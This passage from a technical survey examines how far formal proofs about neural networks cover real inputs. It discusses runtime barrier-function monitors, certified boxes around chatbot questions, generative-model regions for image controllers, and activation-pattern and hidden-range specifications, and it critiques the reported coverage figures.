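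The thresholds are so high partly because the proof has to hold for meaningless images too. If a pattern of random noise has a large margin that a small change can overcome, the threshold rises for every digit. Limiting the search to meaningful images would require a formal definition of them, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that such definitions generally do not exist.

Leino and colleagues' refusal rule also compares a margin with a threshold fixed in advance, in their case the Lipschitz bound multiplied by $\varepsilon$. Their threshold is easier to calculate but may be higher than necessary, and they make it usable by training the network to keep it low. The exact search can be applied to an existing network, but nothing ensures that real inputs will pass.

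### Checking a controller's certificate over the states ahead

A controller meets a sequence of related inputs, and developers can use this to check the next few seconds instead of a ball around one input. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built a monitor that does so for a control barrier function. This is a function $B$, here a ReLU network, that gives each state of the system a number. $B$ must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, it must also satisfy

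$$\nabla B(x) \cdot \dot{x} + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes over time. At the edge of the safe region, where $B(x) = 0$, that rate cannot be negative, so the system cannot leave.

Proving these conditions for every state takes a lot of computation. With 100 grid points along each dimension, a six-dimensional state space has $10^{12}$ points, while a path as long as one side has only 100. The monitor can't predict the exact path, but it can calculate a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future.

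At each step, the monitor observes the current state and uses known limits on the controller's actions to expand this region. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system can continue. If it does, the monitor finds a point between the current state and the unsafe one where $B$ is zero, then checks the barrier conditions there and in neighbouring parts of the region. The same neurons of $B$ are on throughout each part, so $B$ is linear there and the check is quick. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

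The warning also has to arrive in time. Suppose the monitor observes the system every $\tau$ seconds and the fail-safe response needs $h$ seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if each check covers the next $2\tau + h$ seconds and finishes within $\tau$. The $2\tau$ allows for the time spent on the check and the wait until the next result. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a response time of 2 seconds, each check must cover 2.2 seconds.

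The monitor's test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with a six-dimensional state and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 and 253 seconds to verify two small barrier functions for all states, and reached no result for a larger one within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead.

The largest barrier function, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was faulty. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A longer horizon includes more states the satellite might never reach, so some of these alarms may be unnecessary. In the other runs, the function met the conditions the monitor checked, although it could not have passed a proof for the whole state space.

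The theorem requires every check to finish on time, so an average of 16 milliseconds is not enough. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has more parts to examine. A fail-safe response may also come too late if the system is already about to leave that region. The guarantee depends on the model of the satellite's motion as well. If the real satellite can move in ways the model excludes, it can reach states the monitor never checked.

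## Larger regions built from groups of similar inputs

A system that certifies each input on arrival has to attempt the proof, and may have to refuse the input, just when it needs to act. Developers can finish the proofs beforehand if they find regions large enough to contain new inputs. A ball around one known input extends equally far in every direction, whether or not real inputs vary that way. Developers can instead group inputs that should all receive the same answer, enclose them in one shape, and prove that the network gives that answer throughout it. If the shape is a box, the runtime check only has to compare each of the input's numbers with a lower and an upper limit, the same limits used in the proof.

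### Clusters of labelled data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to determine the regions. It starts with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into groups around $k$ centres, and sets $k$ to the number of labels. It then keeps splitting any group with mixed labels, again with k-means, until every group has a single label. Each group becomes a ball around its centre. The radius is the members' average distance from the centre rather than the largest, because the edge of a group may be close to inputs with other labels. For each wrong label, a verifier searches the ball for an input that scores at least as high for that label as for the group's own. If it rules out such an input for every wrong label, it has proved that the network gives the group's label to every input in the ball.

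For one ACAS Xu network, the method sorted 2.66 million labelled inputs into 7,100 groups of more than one input. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest groups, with a limit of 12 hours each, and proved 18 of them completely. The proved regions are much smaller than the groups because the grouping used straight-line distance, while the verifier could only handle distance measured as the sum of the differences in each coordinate. In five dimensions, a ball measured the verifier's way has about 5% of the volume of an ordinary ball with the same radius. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many of the 2.66 million inputs the 18 regions contain.

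The method failed on MNIST. Of the 60,000 images, 3,029 ended up alone, and the rest formed 4,524 groups averaging about 13 images each. The verifier found counterexamples in each of the ten densest groups, and in eight of them it found one for every wrong label.

### Boxes around questions to a chatbot

Casadio and colleagues tested several kinds of region on the same sentences, so the regions can be compared. Their main dataset has 6,800 sentences, of which 3,400 ask, or may be asking, whether the speaker is a robot. A small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons uses each sentence's vector to predict whether the sentence is such a question. It classifies 93.6% of the test sentences correctly. A second dataset contains medical and non-medical queries from Reddit.

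The simplest regions are cubes with a half-width of 0.005 or 0.05, one around each question. For larger regions, Casadio and colleagues sorted the questions into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They also drew one box around the whole class and shrank it until it excluded every sentence of the other class.

The remaining regions are built from rewordings of a sentence instead of from distance alone. Casadio and colleagues changed each robot question in six ways, for example by repeating a word or changing the tense of a verb, and drew a box around the original and its rewordings. For the medical queries, they used paraphrases written by Polyjuice, a language model that produces variations on a sentence. In each dimension, a box runs from the smallest value among its sentences to the largest. They made the boxes tighter by rotating the axes to follow the main directions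 in which the sentences vary.

In the table, the share proved measures verifiability and the share contained measures generalisability, both as defined earlier. "Robust training" shows the best result among networks trained to resist attacks inside such regions.

| Regions | Average volume | Proved, standard training | Proved, robust training | Rewordings contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot questions** | | | | |
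| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 88.7% | 98.2% | 1.95% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word-level rewordings | $1.3 \times 10^{-30}$ | 11.7% | 45.1% | 47.67% |
| Boxes around 250 clusters | $6.4 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.4% | 0.4% | not reported |
| One shrunken box | $7.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0% | 0% | 50.91% |
| **Medical queries** | | | | |
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.09% |
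| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 38.0% | 62.6% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around Polyjuice paraphrases | $2.0 \times 10^{-28}$ | 61.6% | 82.2% | 28.74% |
| Boxes around 250 clusters | $2.4 \times 10^{-20}$ | 4.1% | 6.0% | not reported |
| One shrunken box | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0% | 0% | 37.13% |

The complete verifier Marabou produced the figures for the wider cubes and the boxes around rewordings. The other rows come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier, so a better verifier might prove more. For the Polyjuice boxes and one robustly trained network, for example, ERAN proved 57%, Marabou 82% and α,β-CROWN 88%.

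The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain at most 2% of the rewordings. The single box around the robot questions contains half of the rewordings, but ERAN could not verify it for any network. ERAN also verified very few of the boxes around clusters.

Shaping the regions to follow how sentences vary helps. The word-level boxes have nearly the same volume as the wider cubes but contain more rewordings, and Marabou proved more than six times as many of them with standard training. On the medical queries, almost all of the improvement was in the number proved. The Polyjuice boxes have 200 times the volume of the wider cubes but contain only 28 more of the 11,209 rewordings.

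Robust training raised the share of word-level boxes that were proved from 11.7% to 45.1% and lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding rewordings to the training data left the share at 11% to 14%. Neither kind of training changes which sentences a box contains.

The 47.67% figure is therefore for the robot questions with boxes around word-level rewordings, and the 28.74% figure is for the medical queries with Polyjuice boxes. Both figures include rewordings inside unproved boxes, so they are upper limits on the share inside proved boxes.

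### Rewordings and new messages

The contained sentences, which Casadio and colleagues describe as unseen, are altered versions of known sentences, not messages from new users. There are 144,500 of these altered sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical queries. The test also favours the boxes drawn around rewordings, because the test sentences include the same types of change.

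A later experiment counts only the sentences inside proved boxes. It combines typing errors, word-level changes and paraphrases by the chatbot Vicuna. In the best results, proved boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of the rewordings of medical queries.

These figures probably do not measure coverage. The test uses 44,013 rewordings of robot questions, the same number that Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes, and the medical totals match too. If the test sentences are the ones used to build the boxes, each lies in its own box by construction, and the share inside proved boxes mostly reflects the share of boxes proved. The results fit this explanation. For one medical network, Marabou proved 70.6% of the boxes, and those boxes contained 70.1% of the rewordings.

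A better test would take questions that were not used to build the boxes and count how many fall inside a proved one. Casadio and colleagues held back a test set to measure accuracy but do not report this count for it. Even that count might overstate coverage for the robot questions, because the dataset's creators produced some of them from templates, and a test question may share its template with a training question. Logged messages from real users would give a more reliable estimate.

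Coverage matters because Casadio and colleagues propose putting the classifier in front of a large language model, where it would send safety-critical questions to a simpler system with fixed rules. Developers could promise in advance that the classifier will catch every question whose vector falls in a proved box. For any other question, they would have only the classifier's measured accuracy to rely on.

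### Sentences of the wrong class inside proved boxes

A larger region is more likely to contain sentences of another class, and a proof then guarantees that the classifier misclassifies them. Casadio and colleagues looked for such cases by rewording the sentences that do not ask about robots. In the worst of their experiments, 101 of 40,270 rewordings (0.25%) fell inside proved boxes. One was "You a chump", a rewording of the insult "Are you a chump?". The 101 rewordings fell in three boxes, which they report as 0.09% of all boxes. The verifier had proved only 22% of the boxes, so these three make up about 0.4% of the proved boxes. They found no such case among the medical queries.

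The consequences of an error depend on which class developers choose to prove. A chatbot that mistakes an insult for a question about its identity will needlessly say that it is a machine. If the proved class meant "safe to answer", the same kind of error would let a dangerous request through with a valid certificate.

The reported rate counts only rewordings of sentences from the other class, so it also misses cases where a paraphrase of a robot question becomes a different question. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases from the robot dataset and judged that the original label no longer applied to 20% and 24% of them, respectively. They often disagreed about which labels had changed, so these rates are rough. If they hold for robot questions, a box built from five Vicuna paraphrases would contain, on average, about one sentence that means something else.

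Clusters have the same weakness. Gopinath and colleagues warn that if the training data represent a region poorly, the cluster's label may be wrong for part of it, and the network may give the same wrong label there. Neither the verifier nor the labelled data would then reveal the error.

### Regions defined by a generative model

For images, even a well-chosen box contains mostly meaningless pixel patterns. Another way to describe the inputs is with a generative model, a network $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent input, into an image. Developers can then prove a property for every image that $g$ produces from a set $Z$ of latent inputs.

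*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A fixed formula then turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Specifying the network's inputs directly would require defining every set of pixels that looks like a runway.

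One approach trains a generator with four inputs: an aircraft's position, its heading, and two latent inputs for other variation in the image, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The generator outputs a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the format that the aircraft's control network takes as input. Joining the generator to the control network gives one network with four inputs instead of 128.

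They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause. They used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation for later time steps. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small area near the centre.

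Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, apply the same idea to networks in general. If the original property $\varphi$ has to hold for every possible image, they place the generative model in front of the network $N$ and restate the property over the latent inputs:

$$\text{for all } x \in [0,1]^n:\ \varphi(N(x)) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{for all } z \in Z:\ \varphi(N(g(z))).$$

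One of Toledo and colleagues' properties requires that whenever a network that recognises clothing classifies an image as a sneaker, the sneaker score is closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score. In the original form, even noise that the network classifies as a sneaker can violate the property, but in the restated form only images that a generative model can produce count. Across seven tools and 93 generative models, Toledo and colleagues found that the counterexamples became much more representative of the data. The restriction addresses the problem that raised Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's confidence thresholds, where meaningless images counted as much as digits.

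A counterexample can result from a flaw in the generator rather than in the tested network, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends examining each one to see which failed. Katz, Corso and colleagues noticed that their generator often produced flawed images near the edges of the latent range, so they narrowed the range of each latent input from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. Their proof therefore covers 64% of the latent square on which they trained the generator.

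*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses human judgement to set such limits. People tried to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. They were right about half the time for small latent variations, no better than guessing, but more than 70% of the time for the largest. The paper recommends leaving the less realistic range out of the reported guarantees. This test shows whether generated images look real, but coverage depends on whether the generator can produce the real images.

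### Whether real images lie in the generator's range

A generator's range is the set of all images it can produce. A proof over that range covers a real image only if some combination of inputs reproduces it exactly. With four inputs, the taxiing generator's range is a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, so it has no volume, and sensor noise would move almost any real image off it. If the proof is taken literally, the probability that it covers a real image is therefore likely to be close to zero.

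Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match is unlikely, so they measured the straight-line distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. They plotted the share of training images within each distance. The measure is useful for comparing generators, and it showed that one failed to reproduce large parts of the centre-line dashes.

That share would amount to coverage if the proof also allowed for the distance. Developers would have to prove the property for every image $x$ that satisfies

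$$\min_{s,\,z} \|x - g(s,z)\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is the aircraft's state. Coverage would then be the share of new images within $\varepsilon$ of the range. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and added noise to future work. Their distances also come from images that the generator had trained on, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator.

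Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tested the same generator on images held back from training and compared it with their own generators, whose latent inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting. They also tested generators for an emergency-braking task, in which a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The pixel error below is the root mean square difference between generated frames and "real" ones, which all come from simulators. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

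| Task and generator | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Katz and Corso's verified generator | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, Akinwande's best generator | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking in grey, earlier generator | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking in grey, Akinwande's generator | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking in colour, earlier generator | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking in colour, Akinwande's generator | 0.118 | 0.823 |

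If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.041 over 128 pixels is a straight-line distance of about 0.46, the same as changing a single pixel by nearly half the scale. The generator may be able to produce a closer image than the one compared. Still, these are the most direct measurements of the gap for verified controllers, and none of the generators reproduces held-out frames exactly.

A small gap between real and generated images may not matter if the controller reacts to both in the same way. In simulations from nine starting positions, Katz, Corso and colleagues found that the aircraft followed similar paths with both. This is encouraging but doesn't extend the proof. They also cite earlier work in which bounded noise in the camera images caused an aircraft to leave the runway, so a taxiing controller can be sensitive to differences between images that look alike.

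The braking task shows that a complete verification result can be far from real coverage. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, had left 38% of the starting states undecided for the earlier grey generator. Akinwande and colleagues divided those states into 10,000 cells and settled all of them, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. But this generator has a pixel error of 0.186 and loses most of the structure of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to the camera it replaces.

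Researchers have found similar gaps outside verification. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) estimates the distance from a test image to a generator's range by searching for the latent input that best reproduces the image. A large distance could just mean that the search failed. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) checks for this by running such a search on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. The search reproduced the generated images well but not the real ones, so the obstacle was the generator's limited range.

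Better generators narrow the gap between real images and the generator's range. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that this gap is now so small for strong generators that detectors relying on it struggle. But larger generators are harder to verify. The earlier colour generator for the braking task has 3.86 million parameters, and Akinwande and colleagues could not fit its verification problem into the memory of an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Their own generator has only 29,000 parameters and a smaller pixel error, so careful design can make a generator both smaller and more accurate. With it they settled more than 80% of the cells, although they also had to replace the network that estimates distance with one that is easier to verify.

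In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) use a flow model, which converts images to latent inputs and back. Every image therefore has a latent input, so a slightly noisy image no longer falls outside the model's range. They designed the model so that the latent inputs of all images above a chosen probability density form a ball. Developers can choose a ball that contains, say, 99% of the model's probability and try to prove a property throughout it. They can then convert any new image to its latent input and check whether it lies inside the ball.

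The 99% is a probability calculated from the model, and real images may be distributed differently. Developers would still need a fresh sample of real images to estimate how many fall inside the ball. If the model covers all the classes, the ball also contains the boundaries between them, so no useful classifier can give the whole ball one label. Developers would have to train a separate model for each class, or prove a property that can hold across boundaries, such as stability above a confidence threshold.

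## Regions defined by activations inside the network

The hidden neurons of the network under test already describe its inputs, so developers can use them to define a region without a second network such as a generative model. They specify an activation pattern, which requires some hidden neurons to be on and others to be off, and then try to prove a property for every input that matches the pattern.

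### How neuron states select inputs

A ReLU neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input's numbers, adds a constant, and is on if the result is positive. Suppose a network takes points $(x_1, x_2)$ in the unit square, and two of its neurons compute

$$x_1 - x_2 - 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 - x_1 - 0.1.$$

Requiring both neurons to be off selects a diagonal strip in which the two coordinates differ by at most 0.1. The strip fills 19% of the square and contains the opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The largest L-infinity ball that fits in the strip around its centre has radius 0.05 and fills 1% of the square. Similarly, two images of a digit can differ greatly in some pixels and still put the listed neurons in the same states.

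Deeper neurons can select regions made of several separate pieces. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds the outputs of the two first-layer neurons and subtracts 0.5. It is on wherever the coordinates differ by more than 0.6, which happens in two separate corners of the square. A pattern that lists only this neuron selects both corners, and a pattern that also fixes the two first-layer neurons selects at most one. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves more generally that if a pattern includes every neuron that feeds into each listed neuron, its region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

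If a pattern fixes every neuron, the network is linear throughout the region, and developers can write down the condition for a given label without search. But such regions are small, so a useful pattern has to leave some neurons free in order to cover many of these regions.

### Mining a pattern from labelled data

Geng and colleagues build one pattern for each label. They run all the training inputs with that label through the network and count how many turn each neuron on. If $c_k$ of $n$ inputs turn on neuron $k$, a threshold $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1 decides its place in the pattern:

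- if $c_k/n \ge \delta$, the neuron must be on
- if $c_k/n \le 1 - \delta$, the neuron must be off
- otherwise, the neuron is free.

Their small example is a network with six neurons that correctly assigns one of two labels to each of 20 points in a plane. Of the ten points with label 1, seven produce the states (+, +, −, −, +, −), where + means a neuron is on and − means it is off. Two produce (−, +, −, −, +, −) and one produces (+, +, −, −, +, +). The table shows the results of applying the rule to these counts at three thresholds.

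| Neuron | Points that turn it on | $\delta = 1.0$ | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | free | free | on |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | on | on | on |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | off | off | off |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | off | off | off |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | on | on | on |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | free | off | off |
| **Points that follow the pattern** | | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The published pattern for label 1 mistakenly swaps the states of neurons 4 and 5, but the counts printed beside it give the $\delta = 1.0$ column above.

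Lowering $\delta$ fixes more neurons, which shrinks the region. The threshold applies to each neuron separately, so the share of points that follow the whole pattern can be lower than $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.8$, only 70% of the points follow it. The region can also include combinations of activations that never occurred in training. At $\delta = 1.0$, the two free neurons allow four combinations, but the data contain only three. A proof must also cover the fourth if any input produces it.

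The ten points with label 0 give the pattern (+, free, −, +, −, +) at $\delta = 1.0$. Neuron 4 must be on in this pattern and off in the pattern for label 1, so no input can match both. Inputs in part of the plane match neither pattern, and no guarantee applies to them.

### The property sent to the verifier

Let $F_j(x)$ be the network's score for label $j$, and let $P_i$ be the pattern mined for label $i$. The verifier has to prove that

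$$\text{for every } x \text{ that follows } P_i \text{ and every } j \ne i: \quad F_i(x) > F_j(x).$$

This property uses no reference image or distance. If a neuron must be on, Geng and colleagues replace its formula $\max(u, 0)$ with $u$ and add the condition $u \ge 0$. If it must be off, they replace the formula with 0 and add the condition $u \le 0$. The verifier, Marabou, then doesn't have to consider separate on and off cases for that neuron. According to the later work on minimal patterns, the pattern for the digit 1 at $\delta = 0.99$ fixes about 745 of the 1,024 neurons in the smaller MNIST network. This reduces the maximum number of on-off combinations from $2^{1024}$ to about $2^{279}$.

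If the property fails or the verifier runs out of time, developers can instead prove it for only the inputs that follow the pattern and lie in a ball around a known image. This is easier, but the proof then doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, even if they follow the pattern.

### Results for handwritten digits

For the digit 1, the results depend heavily on the threshold.

| $\delta$ | Test images of 1 in the region (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits in the region | Result |
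|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 | counterexamples found |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 | whole region proved |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 | follows from the proof at 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 | follows from the proof at 0.99 |

At $\delta = 0.99$, Marabou proved that the network labels every image that follows the pattern as 1. For the same network, no certified ball of radius up to 0.05 around a training image contains a test image, so the pattern improves coverage. A novelty check that accepts 95% of new 1s would still accept at least one in ten of them without a proof.

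At $\delta = 1.00$ the region is too large. Geng and colleagues searched only the part of it within 0.2 of one training image. They found images there that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 and 9, ruled out any classified as 3 or 6, and ran out of time on the remaining digits.

At $\delta = 1.00$, they could also construct, for any two digits, an input that follows both patterns. If both patterns had the required property, that input would need two labels, so at most one of the ten patterns can have the property. The pattern for 1 does not. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input follows two patterns. This removes the conflict but does not prove that each region has the right label.

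The abstract's claim to verify a region while "still recalling 84% of the data on MNIST" is based only on the digit 1. For 0 and 7, Geng and colleagues proved the property only within 0.3 of particular images. They report no proofs for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8. For 9, they found an image that follows the $\delta = 0.99$ pattern but that the network classifies as a 4, so the property does not hold across the whole region.

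The proved region therefore contains 959 of the 10,000 test images, or 9.6%. If all ten patterns had been provable, they would have covered 7,815 images, or 78%. Without the 9s, these patterns could cover at most 70%.

Combining activation patterns with balls worked for more images. Geng and colleagues added the $\delta = 0.99$ pattern to the seven MNIST contest problems with known counterexamples. Marabou then proved all seven at radius 0.05 and six at radius 0.3, failing only on the 9 that can be read as a 4.

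### Results for photographs

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. The network has 2,568 ReLUs, and no pattern exists at $\delta = 1.00$ because no neuron is in the same state for every training image of a class. Geng and colleagues report proofs only for the parts of balls that follow a pattern, not for a whole region. They again chose seven images with known counterexamples, and they tested each against one wrong label, the next class in the list, instead of all nine.

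| Radius | Proved at $\delta = 0.99$ | Proved at $\delta = 0.95$ | Proved at $\delta = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Two queries at radius 0.024 and $\delta = 0.95$ timed out, but the proofs for the same images at radius 0.12 also cover them, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The middle entry should therefore be 4 of 7.

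Geng and colleagues point out that a tenfold increase in radius makes the ball $10^{3072}$ times larger. But the proof covers only the part of the ball that follows the pattern, and they do not measure how large that part is or report how many new photographs follow the patterns. On MNIST, the patterns at $\delta = 0.90$ contain only 3% to 14% of the test images of their own digit. To be covered, a new photograph would also have to lie within 0.12 of a reference photograph in every colour value, which is unlikely. These results show that patterns make larger balls easier to verify, but provide no evidence that the method covers new photographs.

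### Removing unnecessary requirements

A pattern may fix neurons that the proof does not need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues start with a mined pattern, drop one neuron's requirement at a time, and restore it if the verifier can no longer prove the property. Each requirement they drop for good either enlarges the region or keeps it the same. The result is minimal in the sense that the verifier could not prove the property within its five-minute limit without every remaining requirement, although a different order might produce a shorter list.

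The MNIST network in the table has the same four-layer design as before. The other network classifies breast tumours and has four layers of 32 neurons.

| Label | Neurons fixed, original | Neurons fixed, minimal | Test coverage, original | Test coverage, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| MNIST 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |
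| Tumour class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.3% |
| Tumour class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |

These are by far the highest coverage figures for any proved region of images. The figures for the three digits correspond to 3,044 test images, or 30% of the whole test set. The tumour test is small, and its percentages correspond to 41 of 43 and 67 of 71 cases.

Minimising the pattern for 1 required 745 verifier calls, which could take 62 hours at five minutes each. Dropping random groups of neurons instead took 27 calls and gave 93.7% coverage. A third method keeps the requirements violated by images altered to fool the network. It took 18 calls and gave 85.5% coverage.

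Some of the figures need checking. The original pattern for 1 contains 70.1% of test images here but 84% in the earlier work, although both use $\delta = 0.99$ and a network of the same name. An appendix lists results for the other seven digits, but most of its entries are identical to those for 0, 1 and 4. It also lists a proved minimal pattern for 9. This is impossible if the network and starting pattern are the same as before, because the image that the network classifies as a 4 follows the starting pattern, and dropping requirements cannot exclude it. A longer version of the work counts a pattern as a valid specification even if the proof holds only inside a ball, and does not state which kind of proof the MNIST results use.

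On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, dropping requirements raised a pattern's coverage of the weak-left region from 21% to 54%, compared with 4% for the boxes around three reference points. In the longer version, the improvement is smaller, from 26% to 32%.

For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns over 8,192 neurons but could not verify them, so images that follow these patterns do not count as covered. The patterns estimated from altered images contained 23% to 41% of the test images in five ImageNet classes, and none of the altered images they generated for a further test.

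*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts similar rules automatically. Its rules can use neurons' numerical values as well as their on-off states, and can imply output properties other than a fixed label. The paper describes uses in proofs and runtime monitoring, and extends the approach to models that combine images and language. A rule extracted from data adds inputs to the certified set only after a verifier has proved it.

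### What the pattern guarantees for a new input

A network computes its neurons' states whenever it makes a prediction, so checking them against a pattern takes little extra computation. If a new digit matches the whole pattern, it lies in the region the proof covers. The activation monitors discussed earlier make a similar comparison, but no one has proved anything about the inputs they accept.

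This guarantee differs from that of a robust ball. In the diagonal strip, the point (0.5, 0.58) is inside the region, but moving each coordinate by slightly more than 0.01 can take it outside. Similarly, a digit that follows a proved pattern may be very close to an image that does not, and the network may classify that image differently. To guarantee stability under noise, developers would also have to prove that the listed neurons keep their states throughout a ball around the new digit.

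The proof shows, before deployment, that the predicted label can never disagree with the pattern. It may seem to add little for a single input, because an operator could compare the label with the pattern without any proof and raise an alarm if they disagreed. The advance guarantee is more useful when the property is a safety requirement that the rest of the system relies on.

### Proofs over recorded ranges of hidden values

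In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied this idea in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* to an Audi network that uses camera images to suggest where a car should go next. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

The first difficulty is defining a right-hand bend, which can't be expressed as limits on pixel values. Cheng and colleagues train a small second network to recognise bends, using images labelled by people. Its input is the values of a hidden layer near the end of the main network, rather than the image itself.

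The second difficulty is size, because the whole network is too large to verify. Cheng and colleagues therefore verify only the layers after that hidden layer. They run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the layer. If one neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, the proof covers every value in that range. Let $h(x)$ be the list of hidden values for image $x$, and let $S$ be the set of all lists within the recorded ranges. The verifier tries to prove that

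$$\text{for every } h \in S: \text{ if the bend detector outputs "right", the steering output is not "far left".}$$

While the car is driving, a monitor checks whether $h(x) \in S$ for each new image. The later layers receive the image only through $h(x)$, so if the check succeeds, the proof applies to that image, however much its pixels differ from those of the training images. The same limits define both the check and the proof, so the accepted set $A$ lies inside the certified set $C$, which an ordinary novelty check does not ensure. If any value in $h(x)$ falls outside its range, the monitor raises a warning that the proof's assumption has failed.

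Calculating the ranges from all possible pixel values would remove the need for this monitor. But Cheng and colleagues found that the verifier then always produced counterexamples from unrealistic images, such as ones without texture, and experts rejected these counterexamples. Ranges recorded from real data exclude many such images.

Coverage is much easier to achieve this way than with balls around images. Suppose developers record $d$ neurons on $n$ images that they did not use for training, and the next image comes independently from the same source. Each of the $n + 1$ images is equally likely to give a neuron its highest value, so the chance that the new one exceeds the recorded maximum is at most $1/(n+1)$. The same holds for the minimum. The average chance that the new image falls outside any range is therefore at most

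$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

With 100 neurons and 20,000 images, this is about 1%, however many pixels the images have. The proof is the hard part, because the property has to hold for every combination of values in the ranges.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how often new images fell outside the ranges. Their data came from one stretch of a German motorway, and successive frames from a drive are not independent, so the 1% figure does not apply to their system.

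Separate ranges for each neuron were often too coarse. If two neurons always have values between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, their ranges allow the whole unit square, although real images produce only a strip along its diagonal. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. The monitor then has to check those differences too, because the proof relies on them.

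With these methods, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided the monitor's check succeeds. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and suspected that the network itself was the cause.

The monitor does not test whether the bend detector is right. Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of all images that show a right-hand bend the detector misses. This probability can overstate how well the proof covers bends. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses a tenth of them, $\gamma$ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but the proof does not cover one in ten of the images with a right-hand bend. For some other properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the detector did hardly better than chance, probably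 because the main network had already discarded that information.

### Whether a network can supply its own specification

A specification should state what a system ought to do, but a mined pattern describes what one trained network does. If the network has learned to read every plain vertical stroke as a 1, the pattern for 1 may include a lower-case letter l, and a valid proof would then certify the wrong answer for that input.

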